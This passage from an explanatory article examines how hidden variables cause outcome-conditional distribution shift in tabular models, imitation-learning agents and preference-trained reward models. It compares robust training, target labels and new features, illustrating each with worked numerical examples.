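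The comparison is not entirely fair to DRO, because the researchers built the DRO methods on a neural network instead of trees. Namkoong later analysed 10,000 DRO models and reports that model type mattered more than the choice of ambiguity set. He also found that the worst-case population DRO optimizes for did not resemble real states. When he and his colleagues trained tree models on that population, the lowest score among 50 target states improved, but performance across the targets fell a lot.

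DRO and tree ensembles both improved notably when Liu and colleagues used outcomes from Puerto Rico to choose the methods' settings. Three ways of choosing settings from Californian data alone made no significant difference. Some of the performance that robust methods can achieve therefore depends on having target labels, which their users often lack.

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) concluded that better accuracy in the source is likely to bring better accuracy in the target. Liu and colleagues found that this depends on the shift. Source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy when they created a covariate shift by sampling on age, but only 19% when the shift was from California to Puerto Rico.

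The abstract of the August 2025 revision of Liu and colleagues' study, retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), describes 60,000 configurations of imbalance and DRO methods. The revision still includes the criticism that robust algorithms typically rely on structural assumptions that nobody has checked against data.

### Models trained on simulated shifts

Newer work uses tabular foundation models. Developers train these networks once on a very large number of tables, many of them artificial. A user then supplies labelled rows from a new dataset, and the network predicts the outcomes of other rows without further training. In principle, developers could include shifts in the artificial tables to train the network to handle them.

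In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli and colleagues (2024) trained a network on simulated tables whose causal rules change over time. They gave it the order of the periods so that it could extrapolate. They wrote that no earlier tabular method had consistently beaten ordinary training that ignores shift.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TAFFY*, simulated a wider range of changes. Half of their training tasks combine up to four related populations. Some populations differ in how common the feature values or outcomes are, and others differ in the distribution of features given the outcome. For other populations, they change the causal rule behind some variable, but they never directly change the rule that produces the outcome. TAFFY had the best average rank on all six collections of classification datasets and all five collections of regression datasets.

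These collections are general benchmarks, however, and don't test how well a model works in a new place. In the training tasks, each simulated population supplies both labelled rows and rows to predict. The network learns to sort out a mixture of populations, which is useful, but it isn't trained to predict for a population whose outcomes are entirely missing. Simulation also can't reveal how many people in our group are graduates.

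Results for other foundation models suggest that they have no special protection against shift:

- *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets. Foundation models did best on small datasets and when the test cases were a random sample of the data. They lost to tree-based and other deep learning models when the test cases came from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country.
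- Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine foundation models on three TableShift datasets, such as voter turnout in the American South for models given data from other regions. The models ranked a positive case above a negative one 0.3 to 6 percentage points less often in the target. Loza and colleagues say that every model got worse, although their summary also mentions a few that improved slightly. They didn't separate outcome-conditional shift from other causes.

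Robust training can still help a foundation model treat groups more evenly. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapted the foundation model TabPFN in one state and tested it in another:

| Accuracy | Mean, before | Mean, after | Worst group, before | Worst group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona to Massachusetts | 78.0% | 78.4% | 61.6% | 69.7% |
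| Massachusetts to Michigan | 79.7% | 78.7% | 71.9% | 66.4% |
| Michigan to Arizona | 76.8% | 78.5% | 59.1% | 68.8% |

On average, accuracy for the worst group rose by about 4 points while mean accuracy barely changed. Someone who cares most about the worst-served group might reasonably want this gain, but robust training doesn't guarantee it, as the fall of more than 5 points in Michigan shows.

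### Buying labels from the target

The main alternative to collecting a new feature is collecting outcomes from the target. Liu and colleagues tried this on the Californian income model. They trained five ordinary algorithms on 20,000 Californians, then added 250 Puerto Ricans, drawn either at random or from the region where the Californian and Puerto Rican models disagreed most (the college-educated professional women described earlier). Labels from that region improved accuracy more. The paper shows the size of the gain only in a chart, but the researchers also report a stable improvement with 100, 200 and 300 labels.

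Adding 250 records can change a model trained on 20,000 if they all come from the same region. Suppose the region contains 400 of the Californians, and 60% of them earn more than $50,000. Adding 250 Puerto Ricans from there, 20% of whom earn that much, lowers the combined share to 45%, so the model now predicts low incomes in the region. If the 250 were a random sample and only 12 came from the region, the combined share would be 59% and the prediction would stay the same.

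Besides the 250 labels, the researchers needed other labelled records from Puerto Rico, where they had 4,000, to find the region. An organization starting with no outcomes would have to collect those too. The revised model would also be worse for Californians in the region, 60% of whom earn more than $50,000, unless it could distinguish California from Puerto Rico.

Labels have a clear advantage when the mechanism itself has changed. Suppose the target's graduate share is again 70%, but a recession has cut employment among graduates from 80% to 40%, while non-graduates stay at 20%. The overall employment rate is then 34%. A source-trained model that uses schooling predicts that every graduate has a job, and is wrong 48% of the time. A model without schooling predicts that nobody has a job, and is wrong 34% of the time. Adding schooling therefore increases the error, and finding out why requires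 outcomes from the target.

Labels are also the better choice when a domain-level variable, such as a new eligibility rule, causes the shift, or when nobody can think of a plausible missing variable. Using them doesn't require knowing the cause. Even a few can help, as Zeng and colleagues found when they fine-tuned on 32 cases. But some outcomes take years to observe, such as whether a bank's borrowers in a new country repay their five-year loans.

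### Errors that more rows cannot remove

If schooling explains the shift, even unlimited labels from the target would only cut the error in our group from 62% to 38%, while recording schooling would cut it to 20%.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) makes this argument about models that are less accurate for some groups than for others. It splits a model's error into three parts. Variance comes from too few training cases, so adding more reduces it. Bias comes from a model that is too simple or otherwise unsuitable. Noise is the Bayes error, which only new variables can reduce. If noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal error rates for both only if it gets additional information or predicts less well than it could for at least one of them.

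They estimate how much more data would help by fitting a learning curve,

error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training cases and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose α is 1, β is 0.5 and δ is 38%. The error is 48% with 100 cases, 39% with 10,000 and 38.1% with a million. After the first 10,000 cases, further labels would be almost worthless.

Chen and colleagues applied this to 32,561 census records, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. The model missed a larger share of high earners among women than among men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced this gap by 40%, but they estimated from the fitted curve that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded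 features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that more detailed job categories might help.

Sometimes collecting more examples is enough, without new features. In predicting book ratings, where errors were larger for female authors, "Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?" estimates that collecting more reviews of women's books might remove the gap completely. A learning curve that flattens out doesn't prove that a useful variable is missing, because the remaining error, δ, also includes pure chance and the error of a model that is too simple.

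### How thin the direct comparison is

The Puerto Rican case comes closest to directly comparing features, labels and robust training, but it covers only one source and one target. Adding English proficiency raised XGBoost's accuracy by about eight points, and adding target labels also helped. Across the benchmark, no robust method was reliably better than ordinary training. Namkoong concludes that better data can be more effective than better algorithms.

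But Liu and colleagues didn't compare the remedies at equal cost. The survey already contained both the English column and the labels, so adding the column cost almost nothing. A hospital that would have to interview its patients can't use these results to decide whether to spend its money on a new question or on more follow-up. The following procedure is therefore based more on the mechanism than on experiments that compare the options.

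### A procedure for choosing

1. **Measure the conditional-shift term.** This takes labelled cases from the target. With 400, the margin of error on the model's accuracy there is up to about 5 points, so a 10-point drop would be visible but a 3-point one would not. Splitting the drop into its causes takes more. If most of it comes from a different mix of cases, reweighting may be enough. Warning signals based on inputs, such as the 15 baselines in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), can't replace this step, because they can miss a shift that leaves the features unchanged.
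2. **Propose a variable.** The people for whom source and target models disagree most are a good place to start, and so are doctors, teachers or officials who know both places. The analyst should set aside some target outcomes before looking, so that the cases that suggested the variable don't also test it.
3. **Pilot it in both populations.** Chen and colleagues advise estimating a variable's value before collecting it on a large scale. A few hundred people in each place may be enough to see whether it differs between the two places among people with the same recorded features. If it doesn't, the analyst can stop before paying for outcomes. If it does, but outcomes still clearly differ at each value of the variable, labels become more attractive.
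4. **Check overlap and recording practice.** Both places must have people with each important value, and must ask the question and code the answers in the same way, because an inconsistently recorded feature can create a shift of its own.
5. **Compare the costs with those of target labels.** If neither purchase is possible, or the target is still unknown, robust training is a reasonable fallback, preferably with a set of shifts that someone can defend.

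### What a feature costs

A feature is useful only if it is available when the model makes its prediction. A doctor's final summary may predict a diagnosis very well, but it is written too late for a model that has to help with the diagnosis. The feature must also be in the source data, and an organization may have no way to collect it from 20,000 former customers.

Privacy concerns can rule out collecting a variable even if it would help explain a difference in outcomes. Immigration status or a history of mental illness might do so, but people may have good reasons not to disclose them, and an organization that stores them can leak or misuse them. Collecting target labels raises similar problems when the sampling concentrates on one vulnerable group. Liu and colleagues warn that such sampling raises concerns about privacy and predatory inclusion, in which an organization offers a marginalized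 group access to a service on harmful terms.

People may also answer differently once their answers affect how an organization treats them. Suppose a lender asks about schooling, and a third of the non-graduates in our target group falsely claim a degree. The schooling rule's error then rises from 20% to 26%. A pilot might not reveal this, because its participants had nothing to gain by lying. The lender could ask for certificates, but checking them would make the feature more expensive.

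We also pay these costs at different times. Suppose recording schooling costs $2 per person, including for 20,000 people in the source data, while 500 target labels cost $50 each. Suppose also that everyone resembles our group and that the 500 labels are enough to find the best rule that doesn't use schooling.

| People scored in the target | Cost of schooling | Errors avoided | Cost of labels | Errors avoided |
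|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $60,000 | 4,200 | $25,000 | 2,400 |
| 100,000 | $240,000 | 42,000 | $25,000 | 24,000 |

Buying labels costs less per error avoided in both rows, but recording schooling avoids more errors. Each additional error avoided by recording schooling instead of buying labels costs about $19 for 10,000 people and about $12 for 100,000. If an error costs the organization $15, it should buy labels for the smaller population and record schooling for the larger one.

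A second target would strengthen the case for using schooling. The organization would need new labels to learn a rule for that target, but it would already have schooling for the source data and would pay only $2 for each new person. Schooling would also have an advantage if the graduate share in the first target later fell back to 30%. The rule learned from the target's labels would then be wrong 62% of the time, while the rule that uses schooling would still be wrong 20% of the time.

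## Learned systems whose context changes out of view

A system that learns its own features can lose a variable that was in its input, and a system that acts may lack information that its teachers had. In both cases, a change in the missing variable can cause outcome-conditional shift, even if the original data were complete.

### Information a network discards

The domain-adversarial network that Cai and colleagues tested on satellite images had the first problem. It learned features that made the earlier and later images hard to tell apart, which raised the conditional-shift term from about zero to 5.3 points. The network was no more accurate on the target images than an ordinary one.

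Suppose the records in the graduate example do include schooling. A network that has to make the two populations look alike must discard schooling, because the share of graduates differs between them. The network has then created its own hidden variable, and its error in the target population is 62% when it could have been 20%.

The chain rule shows that perfect alignment can even guarantee outcome-conditional shift. With φ standing for the network's features,

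I(Y; E | φ) = I(Y; E) + I(φ; E | Y) − I(φ; E)

If the features carry no information about the population, the last term is zero and the conditional-shift term is at least I(Y; E), which is positive whenever outcomes are distributed differently in the two populations. For example, if farmland were more common in the later satellite images but the features had the same distribution in both periods, the relationship between the features and land use must have changed.

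Cai and colleagues' estimate may be too high, because they matched the features of the two periods using a logistic regression, and any differences this simple classifier missed would count towards the conditional-shift term. A more direct test using their method would keep the adversarial network's predictions but compare images with the same features in the ordinary network. If the term fell close to zero, the discarded information would explain the original estimate.

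### Policies that average over contexts

An agent is a system that chooses actions by a rule called its policy. In imitation learning, the policy is trained to copy an expert's recorded actions. The mixing identity applies here too, with the expert's action as the outcome Y, the agent's observations as the features X, and the context that only the expert knew as the hidden variable U. A policy trained on the current observation alone therefore learns the expert's average behaviour across contexts.

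Extending the argument from tabular data to agents is an inference. The same mathematics applies, but the census experiments did not measure how often agents fail for this reason.

The average can be something the expert would never do. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight to it, but the student can see only a few squares ahead. Since the teacher goes left half of the time and right the other half, the student learns to step left or right at random until it sees an end. If each end is 20 squares away and the student can see two squares, seeing an end takes 324 steps on average. It would take 18 steps if the student kept walking in one direction, but the student never learns to do that because the teacher never has to search.

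### When the mix of contexts changes

Imitation can also fail when the agent can see the context but the recordings omit it. Suppose a robot learns to dress patients by copying a carer. Some patients have a weak left arm and others a weak right arm, and the carer either always starts with the weak arm or always starts with the strong one. In the recordings, the carer puts on the left sleeve first in 70% of sessions, but nobody noted which arm was weak.

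The robot works in a hospital where 70% of patients have a weak left arm. If the recorded patients were similar, the carer must have started with the weak arm. But if only 30% of the recorded patients had a weak left arm, the carer must have started with the strong one. Both explanations fit the same recordings, and a robot that follows the wrong one will choose the wrong sleeve for every patient. The carer's behaviour in each context is stable, so the error comes from not knowing how the hidden context has shifted.

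Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the context does not affect how the situation changes after each action, and that there are at least as many contexts as actions. Then, without information about rewards or the recorded mix of contexts, there are two expert policies that nobody can distinguish using the recordings, even though one could be the worst possible policy when the other is the best.

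The problem disappears if the reward doesn't depend on the context and the recordings cover every context the agent will meet. Any policy that matches the expert's overall frequencies of situations and actions then earns the same reward as the expert. Tennenholtz and colleagues also show that an agent that can observe rewards in its new setting can still use the recordings, even if the mix of contexts has changed by an unknown amount. Those rewards serve a similar purpose to outcome labels from the target.

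### What a history can reveal

Sometimes an agent can work out its context from what has already happened. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study cases where the context stays the same throughout an episode, which is one complete attempt at a task. Their results require two conditions:

- **Identifiability.** A long enough history must provide the information that the learner needs about the context.
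- **Recoverability.** The learner must be able to correct early mistakes at a limited cost.

Even under these conditions, the training method matters. Behavioural cloning fits a policy to recordings of the expert. Interactive methods also let the learner act during training, so it can learn from the consequences of its own mistakes. In one such method, DAgger, the expert says what it would have done in the situations the learner reached.

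Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which one of five levers is correct in each episode. The expert knows which one, while the learner gets only an unreliable signal after each pull. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the signal is right 70% of the time. If the learner tries a lever at random and gets a negative signal, the chance that this lever is correct should fall from 20% to about 10%.

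A policy cloned from recordings treats its own pull of a lever as if the expert had made it. Since the expert rarely pulls a wrong lever, the estimated chance that this lever is right rises to 79% despite the negative signal. The policy will probably pull the same lever again, and each repetition counts as more evidence that the lever is right. If the signal were right 99% of the time, the estimate would fall to 8% and the policy would try another lever.

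In simulations of 2,000 steps, the interactive learner matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information. Cloning sometimes did too, but a slight change in the error rates could make it keep pulling its first lever, which was right in only about one episode in five.

Swamy and colleagues also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert could see at first. One robot could tell only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and another learned its target speed at step 200. Adding the last five time steps to the policy's inputs made behavioural cloning worse on average. It caused no similar decline with DAgger and eventually helped DAgger predict the expert's actions more accurately.

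A sufficiently informative history can also protect against a change in the mix of contexts. Once the history shows which lever is correct, how often that lever was correct in training no longer matters. Widmer and Kubat's window of recent examples worked similarly, although their programs received the right answer after every prediction. History helps less when the context changes with every observation, because earlier observations then give little information about the current context.

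### When more information makes imitation worse

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a policy that learns to drive from camera images. If the images include the dashboard, they show a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The policy can learn to brake when the light is on, instead of when a pedestrian is ahead.

This rule can look excellent on recordings. Suppose a driver is braking 10% of the time and, when braking, is still braking at the next step 90% of the time. A policy that copies the previous action then matches the driver 98% of the time, but if it starts a journey without braking, it never brakes.

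To test this, de Haan and colleagues gave policies the expert's previous action as an extra input in several simulated control tasks and video games. These policies needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without the extra input, or failed completely. In the video game Pong, the extra input improved predictions of the expert's recorded actions but lowered the score when the policy played. De Haan and colleagues also cite a simulated driving experiment where a policy with access to the car's past positions predicted recorded actions better but drove about half as far. It averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though the number of collisions varied widely.

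In both cases, the learner mistakes its own past actions for evidence about what the expert would do. The lever player still needs the history to infer the hidden context, because the signals are its only evidence about which lever is correct. Covering the dashboard solves the driver's problem because the driver can already see the pedestrian.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method meant to stop a policy from copying its previous action while keeping the useful history, using only recordings. Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner must interact with its environment to prevent errors from accumulating, so they doubt that such methods can offer strong guarantees. De Haan and colleagues do use interaction. They train a policy that can work with any subset of the inputs, then find the best subset by letting the policy act or by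 asking the expert about situations where the policy's action depends on which subset it uses.

### Language models with better-informed teachers

Developers now train language models in a similar way. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews on-policy self-distillation, the subject of more than 200 published works. A model writes an answer, and a copy of the model that has seen extra information, such as a reference solution, scores each word or part of a word. The model then adjusts its probabilities towards the copy's.

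Robert and Qader warn that this can teach a model to rely on information it won't have once deployed, and they cite performance losses of up to 17%. But their main concern is that the model's range of reasoning narrows during training, so the losses don't measure the effect of missing information alone. Their review also covers only mathematical reasoning, where a student that can't see the solution could in principle work it out from the problem, which is not true of a hidden variable.

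Agents are more likely to face a hidden context. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes methods in which the teacher has access to the hidden state of the agent's environment. In another method, the teacher of an agent that operates a phone also receives the next screenshot. That agent learns from the teacher only when the agent failed and the teacher found the correct action. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), the teacher, but not the student, receives feedback on an earlier attempt at the task.

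*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that models learned effectively from the recorded actions of stronger agents, even though they saw the recordings only during training. The method trains the better-informed teacher and the student together within one model, which may help keep the teacher's behaviour to what the student can imitate.

*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) and *RAIL* (2026) use another solution, which is to train the teacher to act only on information that the student can also obtain. In the corridor, a teacher that did not know the goal's location would have to learn to search for it, and the student could copy the search. This teacher would perform worse than one that knew the location, but its student would perform better.

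### Reward models and unseen annotators

Chatbots often learn from people's preferences between two replies. A reward model learns to predict which reply people will choose, and developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. It can include who the annotators are and what instructions they received.

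In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and lose one unit of benefit from reading about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, while the other 20% gain ten. The information is worth 1.2 units per student on average, but students prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model gives that answer a higher score.

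Now suppose a school where 70% of students have low incomes adopts the chatbot. Most of its students would prefer to hear about the grant. Each income group has the same preferences as before, but the reply most students prefer to the same question has changed. This is outcome-conditional shift caused by a hidden variable, because the mix of incomes is different and income was never an input.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that annotators prefer a reply to an alternative. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between random pairs and a model flexible enough to learn any scores. This ranking can differ from the result of a majority vote. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C. B wins 40% against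 A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score even though most annotators prefer A.

More comparisons would not reveal which reply does the most good on average, because choices don't show how strongly people prefer one reply to another. If low-income students gained only two units from the grant information, they would make the same choices, but the average benefit would be −0.4 units instead of 1.2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same aggregation problem.

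To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score. They tested these on a public dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model's input did not include which standard applied. In one version, the text of the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two.

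The researchers knew which variable was missing, as in the experiment that withheld education from the employment model. In other data, a low percentage would not identify the missing variable, and it could also result from random or inconsistent choices.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then gave each reply a pessimistic score, near the bottom of its range of likely scores. On prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot, one model scored the harmful reply higher 13% of the time with this method and 32% without it. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness stayed the same. But pessimistic scoring would not help the low-income students. Their classmates' dislike of the grant information puts the bottom of its range below zero, so leaving it out would still score higher.

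Newer methods are designed to model the differences between people directly. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several reward models, each for a different group of annotators, and lets their weights depend on the prompt. This can help if a student mentions money problems. If the prompt contains no information about income, the weights can only reflect the mix of annotators in training, which may be wrong for the new school.

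A person's earlier choices can provide evidence about a variable the model never sees, as the signals do in the lever game. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates whether a model can infer a new person's preferences from a few examples. Suppose low-income students choose replies about financial aid in 90% of comparisons and high-income students in 20%. After a student chooses such replies twice, the estimated chance that they have a low income rises from 20% to 84%. A model that started with the new school's actual share of low-income students, 70%, would reach 98%. The two choices therefore reduce the error from the wrong starting mix from 50 percentage points to 14, and further choices would reduce it more.

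### A visible variable that training never separated

A system can see everything it needs and still fail in a way that looks like the result of a missing variable. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they later put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

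The coin was always visible, and the rule rewarding the agent for reaching it never changed. But in training, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end always earned the same reward. The test levels contained situations absent from training, so this is covariate shift without overlap, not outcome-conditional shift. Giving the agent the coin's coordinates would not have separated the two goals either, because the coin was at the right-hand end in every training level.

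More varied training separates them. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins elsewhere too. The amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a fairly large area before the agent stopped using its location as a guide.

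The brake light is a similar case. The driving policy's inputs include both the light and the pedestrian, but the recordings don't show which one makes the driver brake. One way to distinguish such cases from a hidden variable is to ask whether a person who knows the goal could act correctly using only the system's inputs. A person could do this in CoinRun, where the coin is visible, but not when answering an anonymous question about college without knowing the student's income.

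A system can have both problems. Suppose the college chatbot's reward model received each annotator's income, but all the low-income annotators lived in one state and all the high-income ones in another. The company still could not tell from the data whether income or state explained their choices. It would also need annotators with high and low incomes from the same state.
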